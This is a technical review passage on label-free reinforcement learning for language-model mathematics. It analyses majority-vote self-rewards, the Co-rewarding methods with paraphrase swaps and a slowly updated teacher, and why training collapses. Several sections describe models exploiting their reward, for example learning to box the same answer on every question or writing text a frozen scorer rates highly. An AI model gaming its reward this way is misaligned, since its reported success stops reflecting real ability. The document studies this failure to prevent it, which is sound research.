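Choosing easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the model's votes were most lopsided, which they could identify without an answer key. Training on this third stayed stable for three passes and came close to the result of training on all of DAPO with known answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies a similar filter during training, rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong and using negative labels to rule out others. Neither filter catches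 a wrong answer on which the model is nearly unanimous.

The remaining remedy is to keep the labels constant during training. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question, stored the results, and trained against them. This was much more stable than SRT and performed about as well. In the experiment with Intuitor, by contrast, the frozen scorer was the one that failed. A frozen scorer rates whatever text it receives, so a model can learn to write text that scores well. With stored labels, the model earns the reward only by giving the stored answer, so always answering 0 earns nothing on most questions. The drawback is that the labels don't improve as the model does.

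## How does agreement between paraphrased questions become a reward?

With a plain majority vote, the same rollouts that earn the reward also determine the label. A second wording of the question can separate these two roles. The model answers both wordings, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. This is called cross-supervision. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues introduced the method in *Co-Reward* in August 2025. Their expanded paper, *Co-rewarding*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, calls it Co-rewarding-I. On the MATH problems, training stayed stable with this reward but collapsed in several runs with plain voting. On another collection of problems, training with Co-rewarding-I collapsed too.

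### From a rewritten question to a reward

Before training starts, Qwen3-32B, which is several times larger than any of the models being trained, paraphrases every question once. Its instructions are to change the wording and the real-world setting, keep the mathematics and the answer the same, and avoid copying phrases from the original.

In one original question, Sam takes a job for 20 days, earns \$60 for each day worked, loses \$30 for each day missed, and ends up with \$660. How many days did Sam miss? In the paraphrase, a contractor earns \$60 for each day on schedule, pays a \$30 fine for each day of delay, and also ends up with \$660 after 20 days, so the answer to both questions is 6.

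Training then repeats five steps.

1. Take a batch of questions and their paraphrases. The batch size is 128.
2. Sample eight rollouts $y_1, \dots, y_8$ for each original $x$, and eight rollouts $y'_1, \dots, y'_8$ for its paraphrase $x'$.
3. Hold a majority vote in each group. Call the winning answer $\hat{a}$ for the original and $\hat{a}'$ for the paraphrase.
4. Swap the labels. A rollout for the original earns 1 if its answer matches $\hat{a}'$, and a rollout for the paraphrase earns 1 if its answer matches $\hat{a}$. All others earn 0.
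5. Compute advantages within each group and update the model.

The advantages are those of GRPO with the labels exchanged:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r(\hat{a}', y_i) - \mathrm{mean}_j\, r(\hat{a}', y_j)}{\mathrm{std}_j\, r(\hat{a}', y_j)}, \qquad \hat{A}'_i = \frac{r(\hat{a}, y'_i) - \mathrm{mean}_j\, r(\hat{a}, y'_j)}{\mathrm{std}_j\, r(\hat{a}, y'_j)}$$

The objective adds one part for each wording:

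$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{R}(\hat{A})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathcal{R}(\hat{A}')\big]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ stands for the rest of GRPO, including a distance penalty with a coefficient of 0.005. Both parts train the same weights, so the paraphrases serve as training questions as well as a source of labels. This requires sixteen rollouts per original question instead of eight.

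Zhang and colleagues argue that valid reasoning should still hold when a question is reworded, so an answer the model reaches from both wordings is more likely to rest on valid reasoning. But the reward depends only on final answers.

### Different errors, shared errors and split votes

How much the swap helps depends on how the model's errors on the two wordings are related. Suppose the model makes two kinds of mistake on Sam's problem. It may divide \$660 by \$60, get 11 days worked and answer 9. Or it may divide Sam's \$540 shortfall from the full \$1,200 by \$30 and answer 18, leaving out the \$60 in pay that Sam also loses for each missed day. The probabilities below are invented.

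| Case | Answers to the original | Answers to the paraphrase | Plain voting rewards | Swapped votes reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Different errors | 9 (70%), 6 (30%) | 18 (70%), 6 (30%) | 9 on the original, 18 on the paraphrase | nothing |
| (b) Shared error | 9 (70%), 6 (30%) | 9 (70%), 6 (30%) | 9 on both | 9 on both |
| (c) Split votes | 9 (60%), 6 (40%) | 6 (60%), 9 (40%) | 9 on the original, 6 on the paraphrase | 6 on the original, 9 on the paraphrase |

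In case (a), the original question is labeled 18 and the paraphrase is labeled 9, but no rollout matches the label for its question. Every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. This is still better than plain voting, which would have made both errors more likely.

Random sampling improves this case further, because with only eight rollouts, an answer with a probability of 0.3 wins a two-way vote about 13% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. When 6 wins on the paraphrase, the rollouts that reach 6 on the original earn the reward. The labels 9 and 18 can never match an answer to the other wording, so any reward from this pair goes to the correct answer, even though it is in the minority on both wordings. Plain voting would reward the wrong answer about 87% of the time.

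In case (b) the swap has no effect, because the two labels are the same. If six of eight rollouts on each wording give the wrong answer 9, each of those gets an advantage of +0.58 and each correct rollout gets −1.73, as with plain voting. The paraphrase adds a second group of rollouts that pushes toward the same mistake. The rewriting instructions deliberately keep the mathematics the same, so a model that handles the deduction incorrectly will probably handle the fine incorrectly too.

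In case (c), the two wordings produce opposing updates. With five-to-three splits, the three correct rollouts on the original get +1.29 each and the five wrong ones get −0.77. On the paraphrase, the three wrong rollouts get +1.29 and the five correct ones get −0.77, so training makes the correct majority answer less likely. If the model treats the two wordings much alike, these updates largely cancel. Otherwise the two sets of probabilities move toward each other until one majority flips. From then on, both wordings have the same majority answer, and training reinforces it. If both sides move at the same speed, the answer with the higher combined probability eventually wins. In the example the two answers are exactly tied, so chance decides the outcome. If the paraphrase gave 6 with a probability of 0.7 instead, 6 would win. The swap then reaches the same answer as pooling all sixteen votes,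 but more slowly.

These examples assume that only a question's own rewards change its answers. Real training adds up the updates from a whole batch and applies the sum to shared weights. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured the difference for plain voting in Qwen3 models. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own update accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in its output. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, yet the batch's update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them. A wrong label therefore does harm mainly through its contribution to the sum. The swap keeps type (a) errors out of the sum, but not type (b) errors.

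### Results on MATH

Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the 7,500 MATH problems for 170 to 220 steps. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, GSM8K and AMC, in that order. The AMC score is the average over eight attempts at each of 83 contest problems.

| Model | Untrained | Known answers | Majority vote | Co-rewarding-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 / 19.5 / 10.7 | 65.4 / 82.2 / 33.0 | 64.6 / 82.4 / 33.1 | 65.4 / 84.5 / 30.6 |
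| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.4 / 24.7 / 15.8 | 76.4 / 88.0 / 45.6 | 74.4 / 84.5 / 41.0 | 74.6 / 89.6 / 41.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 57.0 / 19.6 / 8.4 | 69.6 / 81.6 / 35.5 | 65.2 / 81.6 / 34.8 | 67.6 / 83.0 / 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.2 / 26.2 / 21.1 | 78.6 / 89.8 / 51.2 | 77.4 / 90.1 / 45.3 | 78.8 / 91.3 / 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.4 / 27.8 / 20.9 | 82.6 / 87.3 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 89.8 / 49.1 | 81.2 / 93.7 / 51.2 |
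| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.2 / 65.7 / 10.5 | 47.0 / 77.9 / 22.1 | 46.8 / 78.8 / 20.5 | 50.2 / 79.5 / 23.8 |

Every kind of training produces most of the improvement over the untrained models, so comparing Co-rewarding-I with plain voting is more informative. Averaged over the six models, Co-rewarding-I scores 1.6 points higher than plain voting on MATH500, 2.4 higher on GSM8K and 0.2 higher on AMC. It beats plain voting on MATH500 and GSM8K with every model, but by small margins. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the lead on MATH500 is seven problems out of 500. On AMC, it does worse than plain voting with two models. It also beats the two confidence rewards, negative entropy and self-certainty, in every case except AMC with Qwen3-4B-Base, where negative entropy does better.

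Compared with rewards based on known answers, Co-rewarding-I scores higher on GSM8K with all six models and 2.4 to 5.1 points lower on AMC with five of them. The content of the paraphrases may partly explain the GSM8K result. GSM8K consists of word problems, and the rewriting turns bare equations into word problems, such as turning $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{x} = \frac{5}{6}$ into a story about pipes filling a tank. Plain voting on the paraphrases alone gave a higher GSM8K score than plain voting on the originals, at least for Qwen3-8B-Base.

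The headline percentages are relative, so they look larger than the differences in the table. *Co-Reward* reports an improvement of up to 6.8% over rewards from known answers on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the score rises from 47.0 to 50.2, or 3.2 points. Its average gain of 8.11% over the best competing self-reward on the same model is about 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-rewards in the ICLR version, which adds a second method with a slowly updated teacher.

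Stability is the stronger result. Zhang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of the votes on 500 training problems, 100 from each of the five difficulty levels in MATH. With plain voting, accuracy peaked early and then fell, especially on harder problems. With Co-rewarding-I, it held steady on both wordings. They also report the highest overall voting accuracy for their method, but *Co-Reward* counts a pair as correct if either vote is correct, which raises the combined figure whenever only one is. At 128 questions per step, these runs covered about 22,000 to 28,000 questions, counting repeats. That is more than twice as many as SRT took to reach its peak on DAPO, but the questions in MATH are easier, and tuning the settings can also delay a collapse.

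Another experiment trained directly on the 83 AMC test problems, without their answers. In *Co-Reward*, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average accuracy of 25.5% with swapped votes and 17.9% with plain voting. The later paper gives 44.9% and 43.7% for the same comparison, so the lead shrank from 7.5 points to 1.2 once both methods worked better. The later paper also gives pass@64:

| Qwen2.5-7B on AMC | Average accuracy over 64 attempts (%) | pass@64 (%) |
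|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.3 | 75.9 |
| Majority vote | 44.4 | 85.5 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 45.8 | 73.5 |

Training made a typical answer much more reliable, but the model could solve slightly fewer problems than before. Qwen3-8B-Base's pass@64 also fell slightly, from 86.8% to 84.3%. An answer that the model reaches only rarely, and from only one of the wordings, is unlikely to win a vote, and training then makes it even rarer.

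### Collapse on DAPO-14k

However, Co-rewarding-I collapsed on DAPO-14k, a set of 14,109 problems from the DAPO collection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paraphrases are the cause, since they differ less from their originals than the MATH paraphrases do. That would fit the three cases, because a model tends to make the same error on both versions of a question, rather than different errors, when the wording is similar.

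The benchmark scores for the competing self-rewards on this training set were taken before those methods collapsed, so they don't reflect the damage by the end of the runs. In these scores, Co-rewarding-I has no visible advantage over plain voting on tests outside the usual mathematics benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it scores lower with all three models: 46.8% against 48.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 50.2% against 51.5% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and 53.0% against 54.1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, it trails by 0.4 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.2 points with Llama.

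Training on Open-RS, a third collection with 7,000 problems, gave mixed results. With Qwen3-4B-Base, Co-rewarding-I scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 64.1% for plain voting. Plain voting scored higher on MATH500 (76.0% against 72.8%) and AMC (44.6% against 39.4%).

### A contrastive name without negatives

Zhang and colleagues call their principle "contrastive agreement". Contrastive learning normally shapes a model's internal representations, but they note that this is hard in reinforcement learning, so they align answers instead. Comparing the formulas for the two objectives shows that this change leaves out part of the contrastive objective, though no experiment has yet isolated the effect of the missing part.

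| SimCLR | Co-rewarding-I |
|---|---|
| Two augmented views of one picture | A question and its paraphrase |
| One vector for each view | Eight final answers for each view |
| Cosine similarity between the two vectors, from −1 to 1 | A match between one rollout's answer and the other view's vote, 0 or 1 |
| A temperature that magnifies differences in similarity | A vote that keeps only the most common answer |
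| Similarity to the $2(N-1)$ views of other pictures, in the denominator | No counterpart |

The last row matters most because a model that answers 0 to every question earns the full reward, since every rollout matches its swapped label. SimCLR's negatives raise the loss for such a constant output, but the reward in Co-rewarding-I never compares the answers to different questions.

*Co-Reward* argues that agreement across wordings makes trivial solutions harder to reach. This is plausible for arbitrary wrong answers that depend on the wording, like those in case (a), but a constant answer stays the same however the question is worded. Suppose that on a hard problem two of the eight rollouts end in 0 and the other six end in six different numbers, and that the same happens on the paraphrase, with another six numbers. The answer 0 wins both votes with only two rollouts in each, and training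 makes it more likely on both wordings. Plain voting would do the same, so the paraphrase adds no protection here. On an easier question, where 0 is rare and loses the vote, both methods would make it less likely. The danger therefore starts with problems on which no answer is clearly the most common.

GRPO contains a kind of contrast, since it subtracts the group's mean reward and so penalises rollouts that disagree with the label. But the group contains only rollouts for one wording of one question. Other work that describes reinforcement learning as contrastive also compares responses to the same prompt. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) replace GRPO's advantages with an explicitly contrastive method, which divides the responses to a prompt into positive and negative sets and raises the likelihood of the positive ones. The negative set is empty if every rollout answers 0 and the label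 is 0. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) interpret training on human preferences in a similar way, with positive and negative samples from the base model.

Taking the mean over the whole batch, as *Reinforce++* (a relative of GRPO described in *SeRL*, 2025) does, would not help either, because it compares how much reward different questions earn without checking whether their answers are the same. If one question earns eight rewards of 1 and another earns eight rewards of 0, GRPO gives both questions advantages of 0, while a batch-wide mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 0.5 give advantages of +1 and −1. The second question could be case (a), where 30% of the answers are correct, and training would then make the correct answers less likely along with the wrong ones. If all rollouts for all questions answer 0, every reward is 1, the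 batch mean is also 1, and the advantages are again 0.

Among the vision methods, SwAV is the most similar to Co-rewarding-I because it also swaps targets between two views. In Co-rewarding-I, the final answer replaces the cluster, and the vote replaces the cluster assignment. But Co-rewarding-I omits SwAV's requirement that examples be spread evenly over the clusters. An equivalent requirement would limit how many questions in a batch can receive the same pseudo-label. The limit would have to be somewhat loose, because many different problems have the same correct answer, such as 2.

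The measurements by Wilson and colleagues suggest why this gap could matter more than ordinary voting errors. They compared the average update from various rewards with the average update from known answers, using the cosine between the two after correcting for sampling noise. A value of 1 means the same direction. These results are for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training:

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the update from known answers |
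|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Known answers, rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Known answers, rewards flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Known answers, rewards flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random errors point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel in a large batch. If they are unrelated, their sum grows with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful part of the update grows in proportion to it. Errors that follow a shared rule, such as flipping the rewards of the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses, add up instead, and no batch size removes them. (A cosine slightly above 1 is a product of the noise correction.)

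For Co-rewarding-I, this means that the wording-specific errors the swap filters out would largely have cancelled anyway, at least early in training. Boxing the same number on every question is an error with a shared direction, so it should accumulate, and the swap does nothing to prevent it. That it would accumulate is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues did not test a constant answer and measured only the first 20 steps of training. The lack of negatives explains why the reward would not counteract a collapse once one had started, but it does not explain why Co-rewarding-I collapsed on DAPO-14k and not on MATH, because the objective was the same on both.

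### Rewards that compare different questions

Several methods add variety or contrast to language-model training, but few compare different questions. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) combines a majority vote with extra credit for novel responses. This preserves a wider range of correct solutions, but novelty is measured only against other responses to the same question. A model could therefore write eight novel derivations for each question and still give 0 as the answer every time.

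*CARFT* (2025) comes closer to SimCLR. It turns chains of reasoning into vectors and applies InfoNCE to a batch of them, matching the model's sampled chains with annotated chains for the same questions. Because it needs those annotations, it can't replace an answer key.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares questions without using known answers. Its method searches for a set of labels in which the model can infer each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other logically. This rewards labels for fitting together but does not reward them for being different. If every example has the same label, each label is easy to predict from the rest, so the consistency check has to rule that solution out. Unrelated arithmetic problems may offer little to check, since an answer of 0 to one does not contradict an answer of 0 to another.

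The closest match to SimCLR's negatives is in MIPO, the method from *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, which builds pairs of responses. The model writes the preferred response from the correct prompt and the rejected response from a random, unrelated one. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on such pairs without a separate reward, then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. This increases the mutual information between prompts and responses, which is how much a response reveals about its prompt. If the model gave every prompt the same response, the two responses in each pair would be identical, so neither could be preferred. MIPO needs no labels, and it improved Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

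But MIPO compares whole responses, so a model can use a shortcut like the colour histograms in SimCLR. A response about Sam's wages is easy to tell from one about a triangle, whether or not either is correct. MIPO would also fail to penalise the boxed zero, because the collapsed model's reasoning on the fraction problem was still correct and so identified the question. To penalise this collapse, the negatives would have to apply to the final answers alone.

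## Can a slowly updated copy of the model supply the labels?

In Co-rewarding-I, the model in training produces both labels, so any change in its answers also changes the labels. Co-rewarding-II, also from Zhang and colleagues, takes the labels from an EMA teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are an exponential moving average of the trained model's weights. Training with it stayed stable on DAPO-14k, where plain voting and Co-rewarding-I both collapsed. But those runs lasted only 300 to 330 steps, and the teacher updated so slowly that the original model's weights still made up nearly a quarter of the average at the end.

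### Turning the reference model into a teacher

GRPO usually keeps a second copy of the model in memory, called the reference model, to calculate its distance penalty. Co-rewarding-II uses this copy as the teacher and the model in training as the student, so it needs no additional model.

1. Sample eight rollouts from the student for each of 128 questions.
2. Move the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.
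3. Sample eight rollouts from the teacher for the same questions, in the same words.
4. Hold a majority vote among the teacher's rollouts. The winning answer $\tilde{a}$ is the pseudo-label.
5. Give each student rollout a reward of 1 if its answer matches $\tilde{a}$ and 0 otherwise, then update the student.

The advantages again come from comparing the student's rollouts with each other. Suppose the student has drifted toward a wrong answer on the train question, and six of its rollouts end in 75 while two end in the correct 72. Plain voting would reward 75. If most of the teacher's rollouts still end in 72, the two correct rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, which pushes the student back toward 72. If most of the teacher's rollouts also end in 75, the result is the same as with plain voting.

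Because the reference model also serves as the teacher, the distance penalty now measures how far the student is from the teacher, not from the original model. As the teacher changes, the penalty does less and less to keep the student near its starting point. Its coefficient is also smaller, at 0.001 instead of the 0.005 in Co-rewarding-I.

### How slowly the teacher moves

At step $k$ of a run with $K$ steps, the teacher's weights $\tilde{\theta}$ follow the student's weights $\theta$ according to

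$$\tilde{\theta}_k = \alpha_k \tilde{\theta}_{k-1} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_k, \qquad \alpha_k = 1 - \frac{\alpha_{\text{end}} - \alpha_{\text{start}}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi k}{K}\right)$$

with $\alpha_{\text{start}} = 0.99$ and $\alpha_{\text{end}} = 0.9999$. The teacher takes in about 1% of the student per step at first and almost nothing by the end. (The formula actually runs from 0.9901 to 1, which makes little difference.)

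Each step multiplies the share of the original weights in the teacher by $\alpha_k$. After 300 steps that share is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{300} \alpha_k \approx \exp\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{300}(1-\alpha_k)\right) = e^{-0.00495 \times 299} \approx 0.23$$

Most of the change happens early:

| Step in a 300-step run | Share of the original weights in the teacher |
|---|---|
| 50 | 62% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 150 | 30% |
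| 200 | 25% |
| 300 | 23% |

Everything the student learns after step 200 makes up only 8% of the final teacher. The original model's share depends on the length of the run, because the schedule stretches to fit it. That share would be about 37% after 200 steps, a typical length for the runs on MATH, but only 0.7% after 1,000. These figures describe weights, not behaviour, and early versions of the student are also close to the original model. Still, a 300-step run tests a teacher strongly anchored to the original model, unlike a much longer run.

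### Adding paraphrases

Co-rewarding-III combines the slow teacher with the swapped labels of Co-rewarding-I. The student and the teacher each generate eight rollouts for the original question and eight for its paraphrase, and the teacher's vote on each wording is the label for the student's answers to the other. This takes 32 rollouts per original question, compared with 16 for each of the other two methods.

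A wrong answer now earns a reward only if it wins an older model's vote on a different wording of the question. This filters out errors that depend on the wording and errors the student has only recently learned. But if both models answer 9 to both versions of the question about Sam's missed days, Co-rewarding-III also rewards the 9.

### Results on DAPO-14k

Each cell gives percentage accuracy on MATH500, GSM8K and AMC, in that order.

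| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.2 / 26.2 / 21.1 | 72.4 / 27.8 / 20.9 | 39.2 / 65.7 / 10.5 |
| Known answers | 83.6 / 85.1 / 52.9 | 86.6 / 87.2 / 61.8 | 49.4 / 78.2 / 25.9 |
| Majority vote | 73.4 / 64.1 / 40.8 | 78.6 / 91.7 / 50.0 | 42.8 / 71.0 / 17.6 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 73.8 / 75.9 / 43.8 | 78.4 / 88.0 / 51.2 | 46.0 / 70.6 / 20.9 |
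| Co-rewarding-II | 77.8 / 91.9 / 48.5 | 80.6 / 94.0 / 54.4 | 49.8 / 78.6 / 19.7 |
| Co-rewarding-III | 79.2 / 90.5 / 49.0 | 81.6 / 92.3 / 53.8 | 48.6 / 77.0 / 21.8 |

Co-rewarding-II beats plain voting in all nine comparisons on DAPO-14k. Its average lead is 4.5 points on MATH500, 4.7 on AMC and 12.6 on GSM8K, though much of the GSM8K lead comes from one unusually low plain-voting score, 64.1% with Qwen3-4B-Base. On MATH, where plain voting does better, the average lead over six models is only about one point on each test. Adding paraphrases, as Co-rewarding-III does, has no consistent effect on DAPO-14k. It raises the score in four of the nine comparisons and lowers it in five.

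In the best-known result, Qwen3-8B-Base scores 94.01% on GSM8K when a slowly updated copy supplies the labels, compared with 87.19% when it is trained on known answers. Training on known answers does better on harder tests, by 6.0 points on MATH500, 7.4 on AMC and 8.2 on AIME 2024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K is easy enough for a model to do well without an answer key, but that would explain a tie better than a lead of almost seven points. Before this training, the model gets 72.4% on MATH500 and only 27.8% on the much easier GSM8K. Something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the form of the answer, must therefore lower its GSM8K score, and the same thing may explain part of the lead.

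Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 12.90% over the best competing self-rewards on four mathematics benchmarks, but their conference slides give 7.29% on three. Taking the strongest competitor for each model and benchmark gives about 6.4% on the four and 7.2% on the three, so the 7.29% figure is easier to reproduce. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the method with equal numbers of rollouts in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. The method scored 78.0% on MATH500, against 77.8% for the best checkpoint of plain voting.

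The slow teacher also appears to preserve more variety in the answers when a model trains directly on the AMC test problems. These are the results for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Method | Average accuracy over 64 attempts (%) | pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.0 | 86.8 |
| Majority vote | 51.4 | 85.5 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 53.6 | 84.3 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 49.3 | 91.6 |

Co-rewarding-II has the lowest average of the three trained models but solves the most problems at least once. The same pattern appears with Qwen2.5-7B, where it has a lower average than plain voting (41.6% vs. 44.4%) but a higher pass@64 (88.0% vs. 85.5%). This is consistent with the teacher's labels being slow to shift toward the student's most common answers, so that training takes longer to suppress rarer ones.

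### What happens if the teacher never changes

Zhang and colleagues repeated some runs with the teacher frozen at the original weights. The scores are again for MATH500, GSM8K and AMC:

| Training set and model | Majority vote | Frozen teacher | Updated teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.8 / 89.8 / 49.1 | 79.2 / 89.5 / 51.5 | 80.8 / 92.4 / 53.5 |
| MATH, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.8 / 78.8 / 20.5 | 47.0 / 78.9 / 22.3 | 49.8 / 79.3 / 22.6 |
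| DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B-Base | 78.6 / 91.7 / 50.0 | 78.0 / 88.4 / 51.7 | 80.6 / 94.0 / 54.4 |
| DAPO-14k, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42.8 / 71.0 / 17.6 | 45.0 / 76.7 / 17.9 | 49.8 / 78.6 / 19.7 |

Updating the teacher helps in all twelve comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. The frozen teacher resembles the stored labels that Shafayat and colleagues used. It does about as well as plain voting with Qwen3-8B-Base and somewhat better with Llama on DAPO-14k.

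Differences in pseudo-label accuracy may explain this result. With Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-14k, a frozen teacher's labels stayed about 25% correct throughout training. The accuracy of labels from plain voting rose briefly and then fell to zero. The updated teacher's labels kept improving, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the teacher and the student getting better together. In DINO, the teacher was more accurate than its own student at every stage. The Qwen experiment doesn't show whether averaging gives the language-model teacher the same advantage, because it compares labels from separate training runs.

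An updated teacher can improve only if enough of its majority answers are initially right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a failure under plain voting, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on AIME 2025 with pseudo-labels that were nearly all wrong from the start. The share of rollouts giving the most common answer rose to almost 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. A slowly updated copy of the same model would start with the same wrong majority answers.

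Freezing the target does far less harm here than in vision. BYOL lost most of its accuracy with a frozen target because that target was a random network. A language model has learned a lot of mathematics before this training begins, so even its original weights make a usable teacher. Co-rewarding-II may therefore benefit from keeping some of the original weights in its teacher, whereas BYOL's target has to move away from its random starting weights.

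### What BYOL and DINO have that this method lacks

The slow copy is the only major part that BYOL, DINO and Co-rewarding-II all share.

| Part | BYOL | DINO | Co-rewarding-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two altered versions of a picture | Large crops for the teacher, large and small ones for the student | One question in the same words for both models |
| Starting weights | Random | Random | A trained language model |
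| Target | A vector | A probability distribution | One final answer |
| How the student learns from the target | Gradient of the distance | Gradient of the cross-entropy | A reward of 0 or 1 |
| Other protection against collapse | A predictor | Centering and sharpening | None |

BYOL and DINO teach invariance by always giving their two networks different versions of a picture, so the student must learn to ignore the differences. In Co-rewarding-II, both networks get the same question. Zhang and colleagues describe the goal as "temporal invariance", meaning agreement between versions of the model from different times, but this does not directly train the student to ignore the question's wording. Only Co-rewarding-III combines a slowly updated teacher with altered inputs, as the vision methods do.

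Stop-gradient alone does not prevent collapse. Training with a reward already includes it, because no gradient passes through the reward, yet plain voting still collapses. The label is fixed within a step, but the next step takes a new vote from the updated model, so the model still influences its own labels through sampling. SimSiam also collapsed when Chen and He removed its predictor and kept stop-gradient.

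The student's own answer does receive a gradient. When a rollout earns a reward, GRPO raises the probability of all its tokens, including those in the final box, so a model can learn to write a popular answer without learning the reasoning that leads to it. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the number of different final answers in each batch fell as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer across whole batches. They then blocked the gradient on the tokens inside the box but still used the answer to calculate the reward. Training remained stable, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best checkpoint from plain voting and 43.9% for training on known answers. Their method also replaces the 0-or-1 vote with the frequency of each answer, so the blocked gradient may not account for the whole difference.

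A more worrying gap is that Co-rewarding-II has nothing like centering, one of DINO's two corrections. Its vote has a similar effect to the other, sharpening, since an answer with only three of the eight votes can become the sole target. Without centering, DINO put all the probability in one category even though its teacher was a moving average. For a language model, the equivalent would be giving the same boxed answer to every question. BYOL also failed without its predictor, even though it kept its slow target. If the vision results carried over directly, Co-rewarding-II should collapse.

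Centering for language models would have to discourage the model from giving the same answer to many different questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) tested a similar method, a bonus for varied answers across a batch. The bonus stopped a small Transformer trained without labels from drifting toward a single answer, but another collective failure took its place and accuracy still fell. Centering alone might therefore not be enough.

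### Does the slow teacher prevent collapse or delay it?

Co-rewarding-II outlasted plain voting under the same training settings, so it at least delays collapse. It is hard to tell from runs of this length whether it can also prevent it. At 128 questions per step, 330 steps cover about 42,000 questions, or three passes through DAPO-14k. In He and colleagues' experiments, plain voting with the most stable settings collapsed only after about 70,000 questions, although with a different model and a slightly larger version of DAPO. The settings they tuned did not include a slow teacher.

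Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, provide separate evidence for a slow copy. Their method takes its inspiration from momentum contrast, another vision technique with a moving-average network, and lets the student and the slow copy vote together. Of 32 rollouts, 24 come from the student and eight from the copy. A filter first removes rollouts with unusually low entropy. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on MATH without answers:

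| Training | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, best checkpoint | 79.2 | 12.5 |
| Majority vote, final checkpoint | 47.5 | 7.5 |
| M-GRPO with the filter, final checkpoint | 79.75 | 14.6 |

Another row gives 79.7% on MATH500. The table labels it as plain voting, but it appears to be M-GRPO without the filter. If so, the slow copy accounts for nearly all of the added stability, but it adds only half a point over the best checkpoint of plain voting. Bai and colleagues also found that using more rollouts in plain voting delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

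The success of M-GRPO is surprising because the student can easily outvote the copy. The student has 24 votes and the copy has eight, so the copy cannot change the result once the student's leading answer is more than eight votes ahead. Influencing close votes may be enough if collapse starts on questions with no clear leading answer, where a few rollouts that end in 0 by chance can decide the label. But once every student rollout ends in 0, the copy cannot change the label. Co-rewarding-II protects better against that because the student has no vote, though a chance majority among the teacher's eight rollouts can still make 0 the label.

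Ding's theory helps to explain how such chance events could spread. In a simplified model with two possible answers, each question has its own parameter, and all questions share one more. Training gradually makes each question settle on its own majority answer. Meanwhile, the shared parameter collects updates from every question, so a small lean toward one answer can grow. Undecided questions amplify this lean and settled ones resist it. With more questions, each one settles more slowly, which gives the shared lean more time. Collapse begins at about

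$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^\star/F(a)]}$$

questions. Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial random lean, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects each question. $F(a)$ is the speed at which a question with initial confidence $a$ moves toward its majority answer, and $F^\star$ is the highest such speed. This would account for the finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with 128 problems but collapsed with 512.

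A rough extension of this model shows what a slow teacher would change. Let $s$ be the student's lean toward the shared answer and $u$ the teacher's. While questions are undecided, the teacher's labels push the student, and the teacher follows:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = g\,u, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \kappa\,(s-u)$$

Here $g$ is the rate at which the lean would grow without a separate teacher, and $\kappa = 1-\alpha$ is the speed of the teacher. The lean now grows at the rate

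$$r = \frac{-\kappa + \sqrt{\kappa^2 + 4g\kappa}}{2}$$

This is lower than $g$ but positive for any teacher that moves at all. Taking $g = 0.05$ per step as an invented example:

| Teacher | Steps for the lean to double |
|---|---|
| None (plain voting) | 14 |
| $\kappa = 0.01$, as at the start of the schedule | 39 |
| $\kappa = 0.0001$, as at the end | about 320 |

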